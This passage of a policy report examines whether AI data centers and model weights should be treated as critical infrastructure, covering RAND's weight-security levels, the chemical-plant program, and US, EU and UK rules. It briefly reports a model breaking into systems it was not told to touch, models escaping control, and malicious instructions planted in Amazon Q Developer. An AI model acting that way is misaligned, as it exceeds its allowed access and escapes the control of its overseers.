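A model could also cause harm by its own behavior, for example by breaking into systems that nobody told it to touch. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

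An official could argue that theft meets the statutory test because secrecy is part of what makes the weights valuable, so a theft destroys some of that value even if the file survives. The statute does cover "virtual" assets, and losing exclusive control of a powerful model could hurt national security. But the harm would come mostly from what the thief did with the copy, and the official's reading would make almost any important secret critical infrastructure.

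Officials could also ignore the limits of the test, as they seem to have done for the chemical industry, but the designation alone would not require anyone to guard the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for rating the security of model weights comes from the research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels by the strongest attacker a developer's defenses could probably stop. A developer at level 3 could probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined government.

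| Level | Attacker the defenses should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
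| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They include software flaws, stolen passwords, dishonest employees, tampered equipment and physical break-ins. A company that defends well against most of these can still lose its weights through one it neglected.

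RAND's recommendations include reducing the number of people with access to the weights and keeping all copies on a small number of closely controlled systems. The second conflicts with the lesson of the Gulf strikes, that companies should keep copies far apart. A developer can partly reconcile the two by storing an encrypted backup at a distant site, disconnected from any network. The backup would survive the loss of a whole region, but the company would need time and spare chips to put it into service.

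The size of the weights also helps defenders. A one-terabyte file can leave a building in about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. If software limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same file takes more than nine days, which gives staff a chance to notice. Text answers to users need little bandwidth, so the limit need not slow the service much. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to use such limits.

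### Where developers stand

Developers do not publicly state which level they meet, as a speaker pointed out in *Security*, a talk from the AI safety organization FAR.AI on protecting data centers and model weights. The speaker added that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, but that companies would probably confine them to data centers over time.

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers its security is meant to stop. In May 2025 it adopted stricter protections because it could not rule out that its newest model would help someone develop biological weapons. It designed them to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically. That is close to level 3, though a company's account of what its measures are designed to do is weaker evidence than an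 independent test. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

A developer can also fall below its security rating without changing its defenses. RAND defined attackers by their numbers, time and money, but AI models that find software flaws let a small team do work that used to take a large one. Defenses that could stop ten skilled people in 2024 might not stop ten people with a strong model in 2026. Developers can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, so the net effect is uncertain. Still, a rating would need frequent renewal, much as a dam's class does when people build houses below it.

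The methods and design knowledge that make models better are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to them and finds 44 kinds of attack. A thief may be able to learn such a method from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had access to the files as an employee, so a stronger fence around Google's data centers would not have stopped him.

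Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by collecting its answers and using them to train their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The copies are usually worse than the original.

### What makes companies follow security rules

A list of good security measures does not ensure that companies adopt them. A developer pays for its own security, but if a thief uses its model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on other people. Developers also compete on speed, and one that slows down to improve security may fall behind one that doesn't.

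RAND therefore studied how other industries had dealt with similar incentives. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of seven US compliance regimes but lists eight, covering chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, other defense contracts, cloud services for the government, health records and payment cards. The researchers also read earlier studies and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

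The research found four elements in all the regimes: a body with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for companies that fail. Where one of these was weak, more companies had gaps in their security.

The clearest evidence is about the need to check compliance. The Department of Defense at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that contractors had not consistently implemented the required controls, including basic ones such as a second login step. The health department found similar problems when it began to audit hospitals and insurers. It was also short of staff. Between 2010 and 2023, its investigative staff shrank by 30%, to as few as 60 people at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply.

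Detailed rules are easy to audit, but companies may comply and then stop thinking about security. Flexible goals suit companies with different systems, but a regulator needs skilled staff to judge whether each plan is good enough. There are so few frontier AI developers that one regulator could probably examine each of them closely, which would be impossible for the more than one million organizations under the health privacy rules.

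Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes protect best, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are. Their evidence mostly concerns whether companies complied, and a compliant company can still suffer a theft. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers.

They offer four options for AI:

- **Government-enforced standards** would bind every developer of high-risk models. The researchers expect this option to give the most security and impose the highest costs.
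- **Authorization for federal use** would bind only developers that want to sell to federal agencies. Rules that were too strict might drive some of them away.
- **Industry certification** would let developers write and enforce shared standards. It would cost less, but the main penalty would be a loss of reputation.
- **Self-regulation with government help** would leave the choice of measures to each developer, while agencies shared intelligence, tested defenses and helped to vet staff.

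Under the strictest option, a regulator in the Commerce Department would inspect developers in person, and government hackers would test their defenses. Developers would report serious security incidents within 72 hours. Fines for the worst failures might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. The regulator could also halt training or deployment until a developer fixed the problem. Even this option would generally aim for security levels 3 and 4, so the most determined states might still steal the weights.

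Mitch and colleagues do not choose among the options, because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects the models to become. But their own findings make the voluntary options look weak against theft by foreign states, since the company bears most of the cost of stopping such a theft and outsiders may never learn that it failed.

### The chemical facility program

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a lapsed US program for chemical plants, is a closer model for AI than dam classes or grid standards because it treated theft as a separate danger. The law firm Williams Mullen lists four "security issues" in the CFATS regulations. *Chemicals of Interest*, a university safety page from UCCS, plainly defines the three that the program applied to particular chemicals.

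| Security issue | Danger at a chemical plant | Nearest danger in AI | Covered by the statutory test for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals escape on site | A model does harm while its developer is running it | No |
| Theft or diversion | Someone takes chemicals and makes a weapon elsewhere | Someone copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere | No |
| Sabotage or contamination | Someone mixes a chemical with readily available materials to cause harm | Someone alters a model so that it gives false or dangerous answers | Only if the model becomes unusable |
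| Importance to government or the economy | The country loses a product it needs | Users lose a service they need | Yes, if the harm is debilitating |

The comparison with chemical facilities is weakest for release, because a chemical cloud, like the water from a failed dam, harms people nearby, while a misused model could harm people anywhere.

The program listed dangerous chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. A plant that held more than the threshold had to submit an online questionnaire. DHS could then require an assessment of the plant's weaknesses, which it used to place high-risk plants in one of four tiers, with tier 1 the most dangerous. Each of these plants had to write a security plan for DHS to approve. The plan had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, staff vetting and incident reports, but the plant could choose how to meet them. The program covered about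 3,200 facilities in July 2023, according to the American Coatings Association's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Update*.

One chemical could have several thresholds. For chlorine, the threshold was 2,500 pounds for release but only 500 pounds for theft, because a thief can do serious harm with much less chlorine than a release at the plant would take to endanger a neighborhood. Plants counted only chemicals in containers suitable for transport toward the theft threshold.

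AI rules could set separate tiers for outages and theft in the same way. A site that stores weights but serves no customers might rank high only for theft, while a site that serves a frontier model could rank high for both, because it needs a copy of the weights to run the model.

The analogy between stealing chemicals and stealing weights fails in some ways. A chemical plant can reduce the danger by keeping less stock, but a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights. An inventory check will also reveal a stolen cylinder but not copied weights, because the developer still has every file.

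### Why the program ended and what stopped with it

CFATS always had an expiry date. Congress renewed it for four years in 2014 and then for shorter periods, the last of which ended in July 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that a further extension was blocked in the Senate on July 26, shortly before the recess. Senator Rand Paul argued that day that the program duplicated the work of other agencies and that its costs kept new companies out of the industry.

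He was partly right about duplication. In 2021, GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal programs and found that six had some overlapping requirements. It also found possible gaps, because Congress had exempted some types of facilities from CFATS. Mitch and colleagues note that another GAO review found DHS had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

Plants could keep their fences and cameras after the lapse, but they could no longer ask the government to check staff against its terrorist watchlist, which no company could do itself. CISA had been checking about 9,000 names a month. The government also stopped learning where the chemicals were. After four months, CISA estimated that at least 200 new facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals that needed better protection.

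For AI, this history is a reason not to make government help depend on a temporary regulatory program. If agencies vetted developers' staff and tested their defenses only under such a program, a single senator could end both. A permanent law would avoid that risk but make outdated rules harder to remove. Congress could instead make the basic powers permanent and require regular updates to the technical standards.

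### Rules that attach to models and developers

Several governments have begun to regulate the developers of frontier models directly. Coverage under most of these rules depends on the amount of computing used in training, often with a minimum company size, and not on building size or electricity use.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty to protect weights | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | None | None against developers | Issued; voluntary framework due by August 1, 2026 |
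| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a plan that includes security for unreleased weights | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
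| FRONTIER Act, from the Great American AI Act draft | More than 10²⁶ training operations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan that includes security for nonpublic weights; annual outside audit | US and participating state attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation per day | Introduced in the House in July 2026; not law |

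The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's order of June 2, is the weakest of the four on theft. The order makes it US policy to protect intellectual property from theft by adversaries but does not require developers to take any action. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licensing system. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, notes that the order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

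The order's trigger depends on what a model can do, so a model trained cheaply could qualify if it were good enough at hacking. But because the NSA's tests are classified, outsiders cannot check where the agency has set the threshold.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their security practices and follow them, but leaves the choice of practices mostly to them. A company that published a modest plan and followed it would generally comply. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company that discovered a theft by a foreign state might not have to report it if no one had been hurt.

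The EU AI Act comes closer to a real security standard because it requires "adequate" protection, and a regulator can dispute whether a developer's protection is adequate, though the act does not define the term. It is also the only one of these rules to expressly cover the physical infrastructure behind a model. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 requires developers who sign it to name the attackers they intend to stop, who must include insiders and outside attackers not working for a state. Signatories must also report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, usually within five days. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the act.

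### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support it. The 269-page draft would have required large developers to plan for serious risks and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department's AI center. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) explains that it would also have blocked state laws on model development for three years. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would have required GAO to audit the security of model weights, which could have produced the independent evidence now missing.

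In July the sponsors introduced the rules for frontier developers as a separate House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would close the gap in SB 53 by requiring developers to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The draft had applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill lowers the revenue threshold to $50 million and adds a spending test, so it would reach a company that spends heavily on training but sells little. A well-funded laboratory with no product would still escape the security duties, although its weights might be just as useful to a thief.

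The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need ongoing review by an independent, government-licensed organization. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says reviewers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment covers much more than the security of the weights, and reviewers could easily disagree about it.

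The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Its sponsors' summary names SB 53 as a target. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, had already called overriding state laws a "non-starter". In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two committees. Later that month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

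The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon, acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The bill leaves out lost service, so an outage that disabled hundreds of hospitals would not count, however many patients died. The statutory test was written for lost service and does not reach the misuse and harmful model behavior that the bill covers.

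### What a facility designation would add

Designating data centers could still help prevent some thefts. An intruder with physical access to a server can sometimes bypass protections that work well against remote attackers. Requirements for guards, staff vetting, checks on new equipment and limits on outgoing traffic are easier to enforce at a known site. If the designating law authorized it, the government could also share intelligence about foreign spies or send its own hackers to test the building's defenses.

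A designation could also directly regulate a data center's owner, which the rules for model developers may not reach. Anthropic runs Claude in data centers that belong to Amazon and Google, so it does not control every door and technician. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put their security duties on the developer, which would have to pass them on to the owner through contracts.

A designation that covered only the data center would not protect weights on a researcher's laptop, or stop an employee with valid credentials from logging in at home and stealing weights. A US list of critical sites would also do little to protect a copy stored in Abu Dhabi, whereas a rule for US developers could require the same protection wherever they store their weights. Weights that a developer has published cannot be stolen, and neither approach would restrict access to them.

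When a model is misused or behaves harmfully, the safest response may be to turn it off, which conflicts directly with the purpose of designation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. If hospitals depended on that model, the order would cause the kind of outage that a critical infrastructure program is supposed to prevent. Officials would need to know in advance who relied on the model and whether an older version could replace it.

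## The proposal for a US critical infrastructure sector for AI

In 2026 several groups asked the US government to create a 17th critical infrastructure sector, either for AI or for data centers. The President can add a sector by memorandum, and Congress can do it by law. By early December neither had done so, and AI companies remained in the information technology sector.

CISA has published criteria for such decisions. A law of January 2021 told DHS to review the list of sectors. The criteria come from the resulting report, CISA's *FY 2021 National Defense Authorization Act Section 9002(b) Report* (2023), which DHS finished in November 2021 and posted later. In ARI's summary, a new sector should meet four conditions:

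1. Its assets, systems or networks perform common functions for the economy, government or society.
2. A disruption would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules, policies and agencies do not manage the risks to the whole sector well enough.
4. The companies in it would gain from the coordination that a designation brings.

The condition about debilitating harm is close to the statutory test, but it is easier to meet because it applies to a whole sector, and losing every AI service at once would do far more damage than losing any one data center. The conditions about existing rules and coordination mean that a vital industry may not need its own sector.

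### What the sector would contain

ARI's August 2026 proposal would create a sector that includes every organization, facility and technology whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. It would run from chip designers and factories through data centers and model developers to the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It would also include power plants and fiber links built specifically for AI data centers.

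*Securing the Stack* (2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, proposes a narrower sector for AI data centers. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that Mark Montgomery, the retired admiral who wants a separate sector for space, suggested a single sector for data centers and cloud providers because the same companies own much of both.

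| | ARI | American Security Project | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed sector | The AI industry, from chips to services | AI data centers | Data centers and cloud providers |
| AI developer that rents its computing | In | Out, although its models run in the buildings | Out |
| Data center that does no AI work | Out | Out | In |
| Makers of AI chips | In | Out | Out |

The requirement of common functions is the hardest one for ARI's version to meet. A chip factory and a chatbot belong to the same supply chain, but a fire at the factory would delay new data centers by months, while a failure of the chatbot would cut off its users at once. Their operators would need different emergency plans and expert help. ARI could answer that some existing sectors, such as IT, are just as mixed.

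AI data centers have more in common with one another, but officials would struggle to separate them from other data centers. Companies often run AI and ordinary cloud services in the same buildings, and the AI may depend on the ordinary services, as Perplexity's AI depended on Amazon's database.

Montgomery's sector avoids that problem. It also suits a concentrated market, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of it, according to a figure in his testimony. But it would leave out developers that rent their computing, such as Anthropic. Developers are best able to deal with a faulty model because they are the ones who would have to withdraw it.

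### Whether a disruption would be debilitating

The American Security Project comes closer to showing that the government depends on AI than the usage surveys ARI cites do. It counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people or national security. More than half of federal agencies are also adopting AI agents, which act with little human involvement. But these numbers do not show what would happen in an outage, when staff might make the decisions themselves or delay them a day without much harm.

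ARI also describes how an enemy could disrupt AI without attacking a data center. An attack on the substations that supply data centers could cause an outage that outlasts the backup power at most of them. Internet traffic from many data centers passes through a few exchange points. Power lines and fiber cables often follow the same routes, so one storm or attack can cut both. These weaknesses lie in the energy and communications sectors, which already have lead agencies. An AI sector would reduce them only if its lead agency could persuade power and telecom companies to protect the sites that AI depends on.

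An attack in July 2025 shows how a corrupted AI tool could spread harm. The attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant with 964,000 installations. According to ARI, only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Spare data centers would not have protected users, because the attack did not depend on interrupting service.

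On economic harm, Montgomery cites an estimate that the Amazon outage of October 2025 may have cost the world economy billions of dollars, and warns that an outage caused by sabotage would have lasted longer. The world produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, so a loss of $3 billion would be about 1% of one day's output, which is large for a software fault but not debilitating.

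AI would probably still qualify, because the government has applied this condition loosely to other industries. The commercial facilities sector, for example, includes offices, shopping centers, hotels and casinos. Losing all of them would be a national disaster, but losing almost any one of them would matter only in its own city. If AI qualified in the same way, its designation would be weak evidence that a particular company or data center was important.

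### The House hearing and the question of who is responsible

On April 29, 2026, the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection held a hearing on data centers, telecommunications and space systems. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said the current framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risks to data centers and leading the response to an attack. Members asked the four witnesses about federal protection for data centers, which Britain had already designated as critical infrastructure.

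Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association for broadband companies, saw a benefit in giving data centers their own coordinating council. Samuel Visner, who chairs an organization that shares warnings about threats to space systems, agreed with Montgomery and called it "absolutely necessary" to treat data centers as critical infrastructure. Scott Algeier runs the equivalent organization for the IT sector, the IT-ISAC. He took no position on a new sector, but said data centers were "integrated already into the critical infrastructure discussions" and that the IT-ISAC had a special group for them.

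Formally, the answer to Ogles's question is CISA, which is the lead agency for both the IT and communications sectors. Data centers fall partly under each, and it is less clear how CISA divides the work. Montgomery testified that its latest public plan for the communications sector dated from 2015. In his written recommendations, he asked Congress only to make CISA explain where data centers and cloud services fit, not to create a data center sector. That explanation would be a sensible step before moving them.

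Algeier's written testimony shows that belonging to a sector does not guarantee much contact with the government. CISA staff had wanted to meet the IT-ISAC's data center group to learn how data centers and other infrastructure depend on one another, but the meetings had not taken place because a government shutdown had put the staff on furlough. Data centers already had a sector, a lead agency and an industry group, and a sector of their own would not have prevented the furlough.

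The American Security Project argues that the lack of a separate sector leaves gaps in the rules. For example, no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. The gap is real, but a new sector would not close it. The report treats President Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-22, as authorizing lead agencies to set minimum security requirements, but a memorandum can only direct agencies to use powers they already have. ARI recognizes this limit and separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines.

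ARI argues more convincingly that AI faces threats nobody manages for the industry as a whole. Attackers can poison training data, steal model weights, or distill a model by training a rival on its answers. A single developer may see only part of a campaign against several companies, so a place for companies to compare evidence would help. The government has begun to address this without a new sector. In April 2026 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill US models and told agencies to share information with companies.

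### The failed bids for space and the bioeconomy

In its 2021 report, CISA also saw an opportunity to designate space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology and biological materials) as critical infrastructure sectors, subject to further review, according to Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022). President Biden added neither in NSM-22, as Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported.

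Senior officials said that so many sectors already used space systems that a separate space sector did not make sense. They also thought the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough to justify a sector. ARI argues that AI differs from both cases. The Federal Communications Commission regulates satellite communications and the Pentagon oversees military space systems, but no agency has comparable authority over AI, and threats such as the theft of model weights are unlike those in other sectors.

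This reply answers the objection to a bioeconomy sector better than the objection to a space sector. AI is at least as widespread in other sectors as satellites are, and ARI's own examples from finance, energy and defense support the officials' point. Regulation of AI developers is also growing, although at the federal level it is still mostly voluntary.

Supporters of a space sector had strong evidence too. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems across Europe and cut off remote monitoring of wind turbines in Germany. The United States still has not designated space as a critical infrastructure sector, so proof that an industry is important and under attack may not be enough to secure a designation.

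### Choosing a lead agency

Disagreement over which agency should lead has also held back the space proposal. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, said that every agency has to agree on the lead, which makes it very hard to finish the documents. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, he predicted a similar fight between agencies over AI. The Commerce and Treasury departments have both taken larger roles in AI policy under President Trump.

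ARI and the American Security Project would make CISA the sector's lead agency. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's proposal, argued that AI will spread through so many industries that its lead agency must be able to coordinate the whole government, which CISA already does. But the government's specialists in testing frontier models work at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and ARI wants the two agencies to write security guidance for data centers together. CISA's experience is most useful for protecting buildings and networks, while Commerce could better judge whether someone had tampered with a model.

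Hayden expects frontier models to come under critical infrastructure policy eventually, perhaps through an existing sector. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the same for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He warned against simply copying the current arrangement for AI, because the 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

### The old partnership council and ANCHOR-CI

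A new sector is worth creating only if the coordination it brings is useful, and for more than a year there was little coordination in any sector. Before that, companies had met federal agencies through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) for nearly two decades. CIPAC was exempt from the rule that federal advisory committees must normally hold open meetings, so a company could describe a weakness in its systems without revealing it to the public.

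Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. The oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cybersecurity group's findings with the government until DHS restored legal protection, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). In April 2026, Algeier testified that the sectors' industry councils had not met with their lead agencies for over a year.

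DHS launched a successor on July 1, 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which is also exempt from open-meeting rules. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* lists four types of council: those for sectors, regions, particular industries and cross-sector problems.

Industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, but CISA's director now has the final say over who joins. FDD, the think tank where Montgomery works, says this could help CISA assemble the right companies quickly in an emergency. It also warns that companies will share less information if they do not trust how members are selected, and wants CISA to publish its criteria.

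ANCHOR-CI weakens the case for a new sector. CISA could set up an industry council for data centers, which is close to what Mayer wanted. It could also bring AI developers, cloud companies and hospitals together in a cross-sector council to plan for a long outage. According to Hayden, the director can also add individual companies to existing sectors. None of this requires a decision by the President. A future secretary could abolish ANCHOR-CI as easily as Noem abolished CIPAC, but that would hurt a new AI sector as much as the existing ones.

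Several other benefits that supporters claim are not new either. Hayden mentions free help with incidents, security software and intelligence about threats, but AI companies in the IT sector should already be eligible for these. ARI says designation would make AI companies report serious cyberattacks under the 2022 law, but the proposed rule would probably cover the larger companies anyway, because they already belong to a critical infrastructure sector.

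Some of ARI's suggestions would add more. The President could order intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share the results with companies where the law allows. CISA could identify systemically important AI companies and give them priority. ARI also hopes for faster building permits and the use of emergency production powers to secure supplies. Faster permits would help companies build more data centers, which might provide spare capacity but would not make existing ones safer.

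### A label without staff

Some people who consider data centers critical doubt that a designation would protect them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". He said a new sector would be mostly ceremonial if CISA lost staff while data centers became more important.

CISA's recent history supports him. Montgomery testified in April that 40% of the jobs in its key mission areas were vacant, and that the administration had proposed a further cut of $707 million for fiscal year 2027, which would leave just over $2 billion. The proposal would cut spending on engagement with companies and other outside groups by $58 million, or 65%. The shortage predates these cuts. Montgomery also cites GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), which found that lead agencies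 lacked enough money for their work.

Supporters reply that designation is only a first step. The American Security Project wants Congress to give CISA more money and staff at the same time. That would meet the objection if Congress agreed, but a President could create the sector by memorandum without the funding. CISA already leads nine sectors by Montgomery's count, and without new staff it would have to move people from those sectors to work on AI.

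### Overbroad definitions

*Critical Risks*, an early 2024 paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argues that the existing critical infrastructure sectors are far too broad to serve as a basis for regulating AI. CISA's description of the chemical sector includes makers of cosmetics and perfume. According to CISA's documents, chemicals account for 25% of the US economy, commercial facilities for 20% and health care for 17.4%. These shares may overlap, but they suggest that the 16 sectors together include most American businesses.

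This breadth does little harm when the sectors are used to share warnings, as the government intended, but it causes problems when Congress attaches duties to membership. Mercatus gives the example of a 2023 Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which was meant to regulate only AI systems that directly manage critical infrastructure. Because ride-hailing and data centers both fall within critical infrastructure sectors, the bill might have covered a driverless taxi and the software that controls a data center's cooling.

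ARI's definition could have the same problem. A ten-person company that sells a chatbot for restaurants would belong to the sector because AI is its main purpose, even though losing it would have no noticeable effect on the country. To address this, ARI proposes that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology classify AI systems by their capability, use and possible effects on health, safety and security. Officials would then use the classification to select members. If they could do that well, they could also use it to identify the important AI companies within the IT sector.

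Mercatus would rather have Congress define a short list of systemically important infrastructure, using fixed criteria. It does not trust CISA to keep such a list short on its own. A definition in law would make it clearer to companies whether a rule applied to them. But Congress usually amends laws slowly, so the criteria would have to measure dependence on a service rather than name companies or types of technology.

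### The White House list of critical technologies

In August 2026 the White House dropped data centers from its list of "critical and emerging technologies", which is separate from the list of critical infrastructure sectors. The change came in an appendix to a new strategy for science and national security, released on August 18, as Willrich (2026) reported in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*. The list now has 14 categories instead of 18, and data centers and advanced cloud services no longer have their own entries, according to CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*. TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* noted that a remaining entry for data storage and security seems to cover part of the gap.

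The list mainly guides research. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) directs agencies to maintain the US lead in the technologies it names. Officials used an earlier version of the list to help attract scientists and engineers from abroad, according to AIP. Officials do not choose technologies by forecasting what would happen if a facility failed, and the list has no effect on the 16 sectors. Dams and water treatment plants are critical infrastructure but are not on the list. AI is still on it, including the large models that companies adapt for many uses.

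### CISA's move from sectors to "crown jewels"

CISA's change of approach matters more for the proposal. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, has said the agency will concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm, rather than on whole industries. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he regards AI as a capability that depends on infrastructure. He said the data centers and communications networks that make it work are "probably critical".

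Andersen's distinction avoids the problem of defining an AI industry. It fits a fire or a power failure well but a faulty model less well, because the data centers and networks behind the model might be working normally.

CISA is changing the kind of staff it recruits. *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that Andersen wanted people who could move between subjects from day to day. Generalists would suit an agency that follows risks from one industry to another, but would be less suited to leading a new AI sector, where companies would expect staff to understand how developers train and serve models.

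In November Andersen said that CISA had chosen about 100 companies for a first round of talks on strengthening their systems. According to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026), a government working group identified companies whose services matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defense. CISA then reviewed five to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value, such as the networks where they had hidden in advance. Companies that appeared on both lists became the first priority.

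Unlike the statutory test, this method considers enemies' interest. That is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it ignores accidents. An AI service could fall outside the first 100 because hackers had shown little interest in it, even if a software fault there would do great harm. Starks does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether they include any AI developers.

An AI company could also be brought into CISA's talks through its customers. Andersen gave the example of an important port, where CISA would need to talk to the port's energy and telecom providers as well as its operator. Many of the talks include an assessment under a program called CI Fortify, in which a company plans how to cut its systems off from outside networks and recover from an attack. A port or utility that relied on an AI model in the cloud would have to work out how to operate without it. If CISA collected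 the answers, it would learn much more about dependence on AI than it could from usage surveys.

The law behind CISA's 2021 report requires DHS to evaluate the list of critical infrastructure sectors at least once every five years, so another evaluation is due around the end of 2026. If DHS recommends a new sector, the President has 180 days to act on the recommendation or explain to Congress why he rejects it.

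## British, European and Australian security law for data centers

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, a step the United States has not taken. The designation put no duties on their owners, and a bill that would impose duties was still in Parliament in early December 2026. The EU and Australia already regulate some data centers, but they use different tests to decide which ones.

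### What the British designation did by itself

Britain defines critical national infrastructure as infrastructure whose "loss or compromise" could do major harm to essential public services, national security, defense or the functioning of the state, as Cook explains in *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK*. This definition is broader than the US statutory test because "compromise" could cover a stolen or secretly altered model.

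The designation was Britain's first since it added space and defense in 2015. The government promised data centers a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the security services and coordinated help in emergencies, according to Electrical Review's *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation* (2024). It also presented the designation as good for growth. Its announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, mentioned a proposed investment of nearly £4 billion in a Hertfordshire data center.

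Owners did not have to do anything in return. The designation has no statutory basis, so no regulator could fine an owner for poor security. In March 2026 the government conceded in a factsheet, *Data centres*, that there were still "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience".

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

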